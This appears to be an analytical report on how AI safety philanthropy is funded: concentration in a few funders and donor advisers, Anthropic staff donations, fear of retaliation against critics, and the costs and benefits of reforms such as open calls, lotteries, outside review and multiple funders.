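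New donors can also fund different kinds of work even if they share existing funders' opinions. Individual employees can pay for political campaigns, but Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient's money, can't because it is a private foundation.

### The donor adviser

An engineer who suddenly has $10 million to give away may not have time to find out which nonprofits do good work. Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project also help large donors.

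A researcher who impresses one adviser could therefore receive money from a dozen donors without meeting any of them. An adviser's doubts about a researcher can reach those donors just as easily.

Advisers also have reputations to protect. An adviser who recommends that Anthropic employees fund a harsh critic of the company might lose clients, so suggesting somebody else would be safer. Good advisers may resist this temptation, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do because the recommendations are mostly private.

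Donors can follow an adviser without copying its other grants. Coefficient says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants that Good Ventures would make. Some of these are projects that Good Ventures can't or won't fund. Donors who rely on this estimate are still trusting Coefficient's judgement. Pollard reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said there is plenty of room for other organisations and that he doesn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant.

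Advisers can also make it harder to tell where money came from. METR's ban extends to donations made at an employee's direction, but METR accepts money from Longview's pooled funds. If an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund and Longview chose METR, the employee wouldn't have directed the grant. METR or Longview would have to screen the fund's donors to keep that money out.

### What a critic could lose

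Suppose 20 Anthropic employees provide $800,000 of a nonprofit's $2 million budget in equal gifts. The nonprofit publishes a report criticising Anthropic, and each donor has a 25% chance of stopping their donations. The average loss is $200,000, but if the donors decide independently, the nonprofit will almost certainly keep some of their support. If all 20 follow one adviser, who has a 25% chance of telling them to stop, the average loss is the same. But the nonprofit then has a 25% chance of losing the whole $800,000, which could force it to lay off staff.

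There seems to be no public case of Anthropic employees withdrawing support because of criticism, but a cautious director might still soften a report. Refusing employees' money doesn't remove all the pressure either. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that METR still relies on AI companies to voluntarily give it access to their unreleased models.

Accepting the money can also make a nonprofit less credible. An EA Forum commenter quoted in Transformer warned that outsiders could portray such groups as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Nonprofits have responded in different ways. Epoch AI publicly lists its paid work for Anthropic and xAI. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published conflict-of-interest policies on gifts from frontier AI company staff. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses such gifts.

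A nonprofit could instead limit how much it takes from employees of any one company. With a limit of 10% of its budget, the nonprofit in the example could lose at most $200,000 if all its Anthropic donors left. But it would have to raise the other $600,000 from somebody else.

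## How the network raises the perceived cost of dissent

The perceived cost of dissent is what people expect to lose by disagreeing openly. They can only act on that expectation, which may be much greater than what they would actually lose. A nonprofit director who softens a report on Anthropic, for example, may be guarding against a loss that would never have happened.

Slightly overestimating the risk of dissent can be enough to keep a researcher quiet. Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in a popular safety test. Publishing it would be worth 50 to the field but only 2 to the researcher, whose standing in the field is worth 100. If publishing has a 1% chance of destroying that standing, the expected loss is 1, which is less than the benefit of 2, so the researcher should publish. But a researcher who believes the chance is 5% expects to lose 5 and doesn't publish. Few people could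 tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, and researchers who don't publish never learn whether their estimate was right.

### Why the risk looks large

A remark made over dinner in Berkeley about a funder's bad decision might reach a grantmaker, the speaker's employer and a housemate within a week. Each may hear a shorter and harsher version. The speaker can't tell who has heard the remark or what they made of it, so it is safest to assume that everyone has heard it.

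Unexplained rejections add to the worry. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected 70% of applications in the year to March 2023. If ten people had criticised the fund and then applied, it would have rejected about seven of them even if nobody there had noticed the criticism. Each of the seven could reasonably wonder whether the criticism was the cause. If they told their friends, stories of possible retaliation would spread through the network even though nobody had retaliated.

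Funders sometimes leave people guessing about what is acceptable. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, decided to stop funding several subjects, and Open Philanthropy's announcement didn't list them. Moskovitz explained in the discussion that critics used extra detail as "additional attack surface area", so he would "choose to be less legible instead". (He has since deleted his account, so his comments there now appear as anonymous, according to Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025).)

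This probably saved him some arguments. But grantees then had to guess where the limits were, and a cautious grantee will guess that they are tighter than they are. Moskovitz also wrote that it had been a mistake to speak up at all, and apologised for getting frustrated, so open disagreement can evidently seem risky even to a billionaire donor.

### When funders share a judgement

Suppose three funders could each pay for a critic's project, and each would refuse with probability 0.3. The chance that all three refuse is 2.7% (0.3³) if they judge independently and 30% if they share one judgement. The critic should expect 0.9 refusals in both cases, but when the funders share a judgement, one refusal means all three refuse and the project gets no funding.

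Real funders are probably somewhere in between. If they share one judgement with probability s and otherwise decide independently, then:

P(all refuse) = 0.3·s + 0.027·(1 − s)

If they share a judgement half the time, the chance is about 16%, six times as high as if they always decided independently.

Funders also refuse applicants who have criticised nobody, so only part of a critic's risk of being refused by all three funders is a penalty for dissent. Suppose each funder would refuse a critic with probability 0.3 and an equally good applicant with no history of criticism with probability 0.2. The criticism then raises the chance that all three refuse by 1.9 percentage points if they decide independently, by 6 if they share a judgement half the time, and by 10 if they always share one. Each funder's bias is the same in all three cases, so a bias too small for anyone at a funder to notice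 can do about five times as much harm when the funders always share a judgement as when they decide independently.

A critic usually can't tell how much funders influence each other, so it is prudent to assume the influence is strong. Funders could reduce the problem by writing down their own assessment of an applicant before asking what anyone else thinks.

### Silence and borrowed caution

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject something but think the others accept it. It can result from what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, in which people misstate what they want because of social pressure. A researcher who thinks a funder's strategy is mistaken might nod along in a meeting, and colleagues who privately think the same may take the nod as agreement.

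Suppose ten researchers all think the strategy is mistaken. The first will say so regardless, the second will say so once one person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. Now suppose the second researcher has a grant up for renewal and decides to wait for two people instead of one. The first researcher speaks and nobody follows. An outsider sees one critic and nine people who seem content, although nobody's opinion of the strategy has changed. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

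Powerful people may find it especially hard to learn what others think. A commenter under *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* described someone who controls funding and works mostly with people who agree with them. Those colleagues may feel safe raising small objections, so the funder comes to think that anyone can object. People with more important disagreements may say nothing, and the funder becomes overconfident.

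Caution can also spread from people with a lot to lose to people with less. Luke Kemp and a co-author wrote a paper criticising the methods used to study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. By their account, senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures in EA could make it impossible to get EA funding, and some of those scholars tried to stop them from publishing. The two said they didn't know whether the fear was justified.

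*Democratising Risk* reports that its authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments about whether to publish it and how funders might react. Those losses were real, even if no funder would have objected to the paper. A senior scholar with salaries to pay has reason to be more careful than a student, but a student who hears the scholar's warning may not allow for that difference.

### What the criticism is about

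Disputing a technical claim is probably the least risky kind of dissent, and it is sometimes rewarded. In *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, an early-2023 discussion of anonymous posts on the EA Forum, a participant pointed out that GiveWell had liked one person's criticism so much that it started a contest for more. GiveWell had also paid that person tens of thousands of dollars. The critic still thought people could rationally fear punishment and were probably right to treat leaders' promises of tolerance as "cheap talk". Another participant replied that the rewarded criticism was technical, and that pointing out a conflict of interest carried more social risk.

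Disagreement with a funder's strategy can be hard to separate from unsuitability for a grant. For example, someone who thinks university research on AI safety is a waste of money may be a poor choice to run a university programme. A grantmaker could turn that person down without meaning to punish them, but they could still experience it as punishment.

Saying that a company shouldn't exist is likely to hurt a critic more than saying that its tests are flawed. Anthropic's staff can fix a test, but they can't act on an objection to the company's existence without giving up their jobs. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy seemed to him fairly relaxed about criticism of OpenAI, but that criticizing Anthropic seemed slightly risky for a grantee. He thought a mixture of praise and criticism was fine, but that telling the company to stop would count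 as poor judgement. He added that Open Philanthropy had become more reasonable about this.

When someone complains about a colleague's conduct, any consequences for them are likely to come from friends and coworkers as much as from funders. They may need a reference from the accused or live with one of the accused's friends.

### What Habryka and others saw

Habryka's 2024 comment on LessWrong is the most detailed public account of unwritten tests for grantees. He wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted people who posed no risk to its public image and who had "good judgement" about what to say in public. He thought it would never tell anyone this directly, and that people who didn't take the hint would "just get less and less funding".

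He labelled the comment as speculation, and said he was confident about the broad trends but more likely than usual to be wrong about the details. He also had a stake, because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. His best direct evidence was that, he said, several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him that a group working at all in certain areas might lose its funding for everything else, with occasional exceptions if that work was a small part of what it did. This is evidence of a rule about which areas a group works in. He inferred the wider test of judgement and obedience from that rule, other people's stories and who had stopped getting grants.

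Habryka thought Redwood Research probably couldn't get Open Philanthropy's money if it tried, though he was quite uncertain. That guess looks wrong in hindsight, since in 2026 Redwood was still getting much of its money from the same funder, by then called Coefficient Giving. Either Habryka had misjudged the funder or it had changed.

In the 2025 podcast episode that Aceso Under Glass introduced, Habryka said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. As a result, he said, a project had to be obviously safe, not just safe. This explanation doesn't require anyone to dislike critics. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response. Moskovitz had earlier said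 that reputation was only one of his concerns, along with limited energy, attention and conviction.

Another commenter on Habryka's account agreed with parts of it, though they were more comfortable with networking and avoiding offence, and didn't mind if Open Philanthropy stopped funding parts of the rationalist community. The commenter reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. As the commenter understood it, Open Philanthropy thought the people involved were too inexperienced and could do harm.

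From this and other experience, the commenter inferred that people close to the funder were under pressure to "stay in line". The same events fit a sincere worry about clumsy advocates, and the commenter accepted that some of the gatekeeping might have prevented harm. The commenter also thought the blocking had become less severe over time.

In 2026, a donor adviser recalled strategy meetings in which organisations had asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This shows that grantees take the funder's likely reaction into account, but not that they dropped a good plan or hid a disagreement. The adviser, who also runs a fund, was arguing for several large funders instead of one and disclosed this conflict of interest. The meetings may not have been about AI safety.

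### Anonymous critics

In early 2023, a group calling itself ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, a long critique of effective altruism. The group thought many readers probably agreed with much of it but hadn't said so because they feared for their careers, their access to EA spaces and their chances of funding. The group stayed anonymous for the same reasons.

*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract by ConcernedEAs, distinguishes "shallow" criticism, which suggests small technical changes in familiar language, from "deep" criticism, which calls for major change or attacks prominent people and their ideas. ConcernedEAs say the effective altruism movement welcomes shallow criticism and resists deep criticism. Their main example is a pseudonymous entry to a 2022 criticism contest, which warned about conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires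 such as Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. The entry won no prize, and FTX collapsed soon afterwards.

Anyone can check that the entry was submitted and didn't win. ConcernedEAs inferred from "contextual evidence" that deep criticism would drastically reduce a person's chance of a grant. They believed that funders would tell each other about a critical application, but the contest couldn't show this. Judges can also overlook a good warning without wanting to punish its author.

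Some readers thought ConcernedEAs hadn't ruled out the simpler explanation that people rejected many deep criticisms because the arguments were bad. One reader, who had worked in charities and academia, found that people there took offence much faster than effective altruists did.

The number of anonymous accounts is a poor measure of how many people fear funders. One anonymous participant in *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* stayed anonymous to avoid journalists and search engines, but was happy to express the same opinions at a local EA group. Another suggested that people overstate their fear of professional retaliation because it sounds more respectable than a fear of being "looked at funny".

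The same discussion contains a plausible account of how the fear could sustain itself. A few people say that criticism has harmed them, so others post anonymously. Readers see the anonymous posts, conclude that criticism is dangerous, and hide their own names. This could happen even if the first stories were exaggerated.

Anonymity lets people say things they would otherwise keep to themselves, but it weakens their evidence. Readers can't ask whether a critic has a grudge or how close they were to the events, and may not be able to tell whether five accounts belong to five critics or one. ConcernedEAs say on their EA Forum profile that they will probably stay anonymous until "costly signals" show that deep criticism won't damage a person's prospects. That is a reasonable demand, but funders can't easily meet it if the critics they would need to treat well never identify themselves.

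### Critics who did well

In his November 2024 post about rejections, Muehlhauser also said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including some who doubted that AI posed any catastrophic risk. Several grantees regularly criticised frontier AI companies in their official communications, though he thought such criticism was too rare. He later posted a list of examples a colleague had collected.

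The list is good evidence that people can criticise an AI company and still get a grant. It can't show how often such criticism leads to a rejection, because it didn't include critics whom Open Philanthropy had turned down. Most of the examples were also of criticism of AI companies, not of the donor. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy's staff seemed happy to work with their critics, but guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures.

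Some of the limits Habryka described were real, though narrower than he claimed. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, but said this was far from refusing anything "even slightly right of center" and that his team recommended such projects to other donors. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider funding more of this work, as well as research on whether AI systems deserve moral concern. A group that had assumed the 2024 limits were permanent would have been too cautious.

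Moskovitz also accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", trusting Habryka's reading of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt. He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it, and that, as far as he knew, nobody had been fired over the disagreement.

*The number of burner accounts is too damn high* contains similar evidence from employers and other critics. Someone at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said it ignored applicants' forum history when hiring and relied mainly on test tasks. Another participant had criticised eleven organisations, including Open Philanthropy and MIRI, and guessed that they had personally benefited overall from doing so. But a third said an influential person had explicitly refused to support their project because of their opinions. All three accounts are hard to check, and people who find criticising rewarding are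 more likely to keep doing it and to say so.

Forum votes don't suggest that readers want to silence critics. ConcernedEAs' account had 413 karma, so it had received considerably more support than opposition, at least by the forum's weighted count. People also criticise the largest funder under what appear to be their own names. For example, *Eric Dalva's quick takes* called Coefficient Giving's decision to give more money to GiveWell "a bad one". But a post that is popular with readers can still annoy the one person who decides on its author's grant.

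Habryka himself is the most striking counterexample. After years of publicly criticizing Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz, he launched the Lightcone Commons platform with Moskovitz among its donors. Habryka (2026) writes in *Lightcone Commons* that Moskovitz planned to double his initial $5 million over the first year if the first round went well. No donor or evaluator can veto a grant that another donor wants to make. The platform charges a fee of up to 3%, so it would receive up to $150,000 from a $5 million contribution by Moskovitz.

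Habryka's experience shows that a severe critic can still work with the person he criticised, but it is less reassuring for a junior researcher. Habryka already ran LessWrong, had spent years building grant software and had Jaan Tallinn's backing. A researcher with one grant and no such record has much less to offer a donor they have offended. Moskovitz also keeps control over which evaluators' recommendations guide his donations.

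### How to tell real penalties from feared ones

Funders' own records could show whether critics are penalized, which a few stories of retaliation or tolerance can't. A fund that scores applications could ask outside reviewers to rate the proposals without names, then check whether it gave its public critics lower scores than other applicants with equally good proposals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 30% refusal rate and a 20% one at the usual significance level, the fund would need about 290 people in each group. AI safety probably doesn't have 290 public critics applying to one fund in a year, so several funders would have to combine their records.

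An experiment could separate a penalty for disagreement from a penalty for arguing badly. Grantmakers could agree to rate practice applications, each with an essay as a writing sample. Half the applications, chosen at random, would include an essay attacking the funder's strategy, and the other half an equally well-argued essay defending it. If the applications with the critical essay scored lower, grantmakers would be penalising the conclusion itself. Grantmakers who guessed the purpose might score more fairly than usual, so the organisers would need to vary other details too.

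Neither method would reach people who had already decided to keep quiet. An anonymous survey could ask researchers what they think of a funder's strategy, how many colleagues they think agree with them, and what they have avoided saying. If 60% disagreed with the strategy but typically guessed that only 20% did, that would be strong evidence of pluralistic ignorance. The survey could also ask how likely they think a critic is to lose a grant, and their answers could be compared with the funders' records. If the fear was exaggerated, publishing the comparison would probably reassure people more than another promise of tolerance. If it was accurate, the funders would need to change how they make decisions.

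## When high-trust funding is efficient and when it is insular

Changing how funders decide would have a drawback, because backing someone they already know is often the fastest way to make a good grant and takes the least work. A Manifund staff member recalled waiting about five months for SFF to decide on an application that led to a $90,000 grant, though two to three months had been normal before. A grantee who gets an answer a month sooner can often hire a month sooner. A grantmaker who has watched the applicant work can skip much of the checking that causes the delay.

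Personal knowledge is also hard to replace in a young field. AI safety researchers disagree about what good work looks like, so nobody can write down a standard for a stranger to apply. A mentor, though, may be able to tell whether a student's odd result is worth pursuing for another six months. Open calls for applications quickly run into this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results* describes one that drew 656 applications on many subjects, and the organiser turned some away because there was no one qualified to evaluate them.

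Reviewers for that call also feared that some projects would do harm if they succeeded, for instance by helping terrorists or people who make AI more capable. A close network can help prevent this, because funders can warn each other about a dangerous project before anyone funds it, and an applicant who values their good opinion may drop the project if they ask.

### The costs of relying on acquaintances

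Grantmakers who mostly fund people they know will miss good people they have never met, and they rarely find out, because nobody keeps a record of projects that never started. They are also likely to share their acquaintances' mistakes. If everyone in a circle expects AI to be dangerous in one particular way, researchers won't propose work on other dangers and grantmakers won't notice that it's missing.

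People outside the circle may also trust its work less. Peer review and formal qualifications slow other sciences down, but Transformer argues that they earn scientists public trust, which AI safety gave up when it built its own institutions. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a survey from about 2024 that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's big mistakes. Insularity was one of their two main complaints. One of them, the METR researcher Daniel Filan, said to imagine that people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

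The seventeen insiders' worry about how the public sees the field is plausible, though they can't tell us what the public thinks. An official who learns that a safety report's author, funder and reviewer are friends may discount the report even if it is correct. The loss of credibility affects the whole field, so a grantmaker in a hurry has little reason to consider it.

### When a network runs out

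In a hypothetical example, a funder can look for projects among 100 people it knows or 1,000 strangers who answer an open call. The people it knows are better on average and easier to vet.

| | Known network | Open call |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share with a good project | 20% | 5% |
| Cost of vetting each one | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Total cost of vetting | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
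| Good projects found | 20 | 50 |
| Vetting cost per good project | $5,000 | $40,000 |

The network is eight times cheaper per good project, but it contains only 20 of them. If each needs $200,000, a funder with $4 million for grants can spend it all on people it knows. A funder with $14 million could support all 70 good projects, but it would also need to run the open call to find the rest.

Once the network has no more good projects, the funder has to choose between a stranger's good project, which costs $240,000 including the search, and an acquaintance's weaker one, which costs about $200,000. The stranger's project is the better buy unless the weaker one would do at least five-sixths as much good.

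A quick first screen of each application makes the open call much cheaper. MATS already uses a language model for this kind of screen. If the screen costs $100 per application and removes 80% of the weak projects but also 10% of the good ones, the funder fully vets 235 applications and finds 45 good projects, spending about $12,700 on screening and vetting for each good project. The five good applicants the screen removes are probably the unusual ones, so somebody should check a sample of the rejections.

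The example is too favorable to open calls in one way, because it assumes that vetting never fails. If the funder accepts 80% of good projects and 10% of weak ones, it will fund 16 good and 8 weak projects from the network, but 40 good and 95 weak ones from the open call. To match the network's ratio of good to weak projects, it could accept only about 2% of the weak ones in the open call. Small trial grants would limit the damage from funding weak projects.

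AI safety funders expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as they gave in 2025, and grantmakers can't triple the number of people they know well in a year. They can reach more people by asking their contacts for names, but searching among strangers is probably now worth the effort for the largest funders.

### What other ways of funding have achieved

Biomedicine offers good evidence for trusting researchers. In 1980, reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) advised Mario Capecchi to drop a project on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting technique. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso asked in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) whether funders could encourage such risky projects by tolerating failure.

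"Incentives and Creativity" examines the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which funds "people, not projects". HHMI appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and keeps paying those it drops for two more years while they look for other funding. A typical NIH grant pays for a specified project over three to five years, and a failure makes renewal unlikely.

Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated that HHMI's support led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any paper they had published before their appointment, which suggests they took more risks. HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and the extra money and prestige may explain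 some of the difference.

However, HHMI's trust isn't based on friendship. Universities nominate the candidates, the panel that decides on renewal excludes HHMI's own researchers, and the second review depends much more on results than the first does. The study therefore supports long, flexible grants with an independent check later. AI safety funders often make short grants instead and let the person who made the grant decide whether to renew it.

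A funder can also move quickly without knowing its applicants. Fast Grants began funding COVID-19 research in April 2020. It dealt with its first batch of applications over the Easter weekend, according to Borthwick's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (2022). The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 serious ones within a week, according to RealKM's *COVID-19 pandemic demonstrates both strength and weakness of science funding models* (2021). They made more than 260 grants in 2020.

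Only established researchers already working on COVID-19 could apply to Fast Grants, and a large fraction of the grants went to people at the top twenty institutions. The program seems to have relied on the reputation of universities instead of personal acquaintance, which favors applicants unknown to the funders if they work at a university like Stanford.

The founders later surveyed the recipients, and Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, while 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. Grateful recipients may exaggerate, and the survey left out rejected applicants, so it can't show that quick decisions picked the best projects. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (2019) found that rapid-response grants from the US National Science Foundation were significantly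 less novel than its ordinary ones. Emergencies may call for familiar methods, and hurried reviewers may also prefer them.

Some funders now use partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove weak applications and the funder picks at random from the rest. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes such a trial with small grants in the humanities and social sciences. Applications rose by about 70%, and around 60% of applicants passed the quality check and entered the draw.

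The share of awards held by researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%. So most of the change came from who applied, not from how the Academy chose among them. Strangers may be more willing to apply if they believe they have a fair chance. The Academy doesn't yet know whether the lottery led to better or worse research.

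Unsuccessful applicants also seem to accept a lottery's result more readily, according to the Academy's chief executive in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). This could be valuable in AI safety, where people wonder what a rejection means, because someone who loses a draw has no reason to suspect retaliation. But *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a weaker proposal can win while a clearly stronger one loses. A funder might accept that for grants of £10,000, the size the Academy offers, but hardly when funding a $5 million organisation.

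Regranting and the S-process give a single enthusiast more weight, so that person can fund something everyone else would reject. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tests a similar idea on 10,625 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR had rejected. It ranks them in several ways and compares how often other researchers later cited the top papers in each ranking.

Picking papers with one unusually keen reviewer worked about as well as picking at random. Picking those with the highest average scores did better, by 7.75 percentile points. But ICLR's reviewers weren't using a scarce vote, and a regrantor may know things about an applicant that a paper doesn't show. Wang also cites research on ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects at their own discretion. The directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, with no significant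 drop in short-term performance. A regrantor's enthusiasm is probably worth following when they can explain what they know that others don't.

Anonymous review would stop a famous name from swaying a grantmaker, but it would also hide the applicant's record, which is often the best evidence available. It probably wouldn't help unusual ideas get funded, judging by Boudreau and colleagues' competition. A funder could have someone score the plan without seeing the applicant's name, then consider the record separately.

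AI safety funders have tried both regranting and open calls, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of their results. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* invited anyone to apply for a share of $5 million through a form that took an hour or two, and offered an answer within 14 days to applicants who chose that option. So open calls can be quick, at least in principle. Manifund's success stories, such as Timaeus, show that regrantors can find good projects early, but not how often they do. A funder could learn more by asking outsiders to judge old grants without telling them which had come from an open call.

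### Two funders or one twice the size

The donor adviser who recalled organisations asking what Coefficient Giving would think did so while arguing that two funders of its size would be better than one twice as big. With one dominant funder, a single programme officer's uncertain decision can determine whether a grantee survives. A second funder could decide a close case differently, and would still be there if the first lost its money or reputation, as FTX did.

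The adviser tests for over-concentration by asking whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the current one left. AI safety does badly on this test, because ten of the other twelve funders in Manifund's table expect to give at most a tenth as much as Coefficient.

The adviser also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, so money sent to the biggest ones may sit unused. Giving in a single field may grow faster, since Coefficient's AI safety giving is on course to more than double in 2026.

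A new funder would have drawbacks too. It might poach experienced grantmakers from Coefficient, make worse grants for its first few years and sometimes pay twice for the same thing. It would also add little if it hired people with the same opinions. The adviser replies that plenty of capable people work outside effective altruism and mentions that about 260,000 aid professionals have recently lost their jobs.

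The adviser treats another objection as more serious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead with something on their own. Even if their judgements are right on average, the most optimistic person decides what happens. If each of N funders independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them funds it is:

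P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues' main example implies a p of about 16%. The table also shows how often all funders would reject a good project if each rejected it with the same probability.

| Funders | Someone funds a harmful project | Everyone rejects a good project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 3% |
| 4 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 15 | 93% | almost never |

Adding a second funder raises the risk of funding a harmful project by 13 percentage points and lowers the risk of missing a good one by the same amount. Whether this is an improvement depends on what people propose. If they propose 90 good projects and 10 harmful ones, the second funder would add about 12 good projects and 1.3 harmful ones. That is worthwhile if a harmful project does less than nine times as much damage as a good one does good, which seems likely for most research grants but is much less clear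 for a project that might help someone build a weapon.

The adviser accepts the danger but thinks it is an argument against having hundreds of funders, not against having a handful. There is probably enough money for fewer than fifteen large funders. A few funders who share their assessments are "barely unilateralists at all", whereas a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that the tallest person decides, so the adviser's other claim, that none of the paper's remedies gives the decision to one person, isn't quite right. The rule would remove the curse, but they dislike it because it offers no protection against that person's errors. A majority vote does better, since three independent funders would approve the harmful project 7% of the time, compared with 16% for one funder alone.

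Funders can also protect themselves without voting, by demanding stronger evidence when others could act too. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility avoid much of the problem. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action, citing the paper's own admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Mavericks have often been right, though people may remember their successes better than their failures.

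Funders who discuss every applicant can end up sharing one judgement, a drawback of comparing notes that the adviser's reply leaves out. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) warned in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that better coordination can strengthen groups that are already powerful. Funders could limit both problems by discussing only projects that one of them considers dangerous.

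The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block something. Suppose that any of five advisers can block an application by raising a doubt in private, and each wrongly doubts a good applicant 16% of the time. Only 42% of good applicants would get through. A network that rejects people over a single bad reference will lose good people even if all its members are fair.

### What practical changes would cost

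Funders don't have to give up personal knowledge to reduce these problems. The costs below are rough guesses.

| Change | Rough cost | What it would help with | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | $50,000 for one round, or $600,000 a year at a large funder | Unexplained decisions | Personal judgement on each criterion |
| Outside reviewers | $180,000 for 200 applications | Shared blind spots and weak outside credibility | Bias in which projects reach them |
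| Open calls | $570,000 for 1,000 applications, with a cheap first screen | Missed outsiders | Bias in the final choice |
| Rotating grantmakers | A delay of $2.5 million in grants at each handover | Dependence on one person's opinion | Opinions that all the staff share |
| Separating complaints from funding advice | One or two salaries | Fear of confiding in someone who advises funders | Informal gossip |

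Both cost figures for written criteria come from CAIP's former head. The larger one is for a funder that gives more than $100 million a year to AI governance, so it is about half a percent of its annual grants in the field. That seems cheap for telling applicants how they will be judged.

The estimate for outside reviewers assumes that two people spend three hours each on every application, at $150 an hour. The reviewers should not depend on the funder, or they will have the same reasons for caution as its grantees. A statistician who has never thought about AI catastrophe can still notice that an experiment lacks a control group. The funder's own staff could then judge whether the research question matters.

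Open calls are most useful to applicants funders haven't heard of, and they become better value as budgets grow. But funders need enough staff to read the applications, or these applicants will spend hours on proposals that nobody considers properly.

Rotating grantmakers looks like the worst trade-off at the moment. If a grantmaker who directs $30 million a year needs a month to hand over, about $2.5 million in grants would be delayed, and the successor would lack some of the personal knowledge that made the first grantmaker useful. There seems to be no evidence from AI safety about whether rotation improves decisions. A less disruptive version would keep grantmakers in their jobs but give every second renewal to a colleague who hasn't worked with the grantee.

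Separating complaints from funding advice costs little, but it needs an exception for serious harm. If staff who hear complaints could never warn a funder, someone with a record of serious misconduct might get money to run a programme for students. Staff could be allowed to pass on a warning only when they have good evidence of serious harm that bears on the proposed work, and they would tell the applicant its substance unless that would put somebody in danger. This would keep vague unease about someone's personality out of the grant decision.
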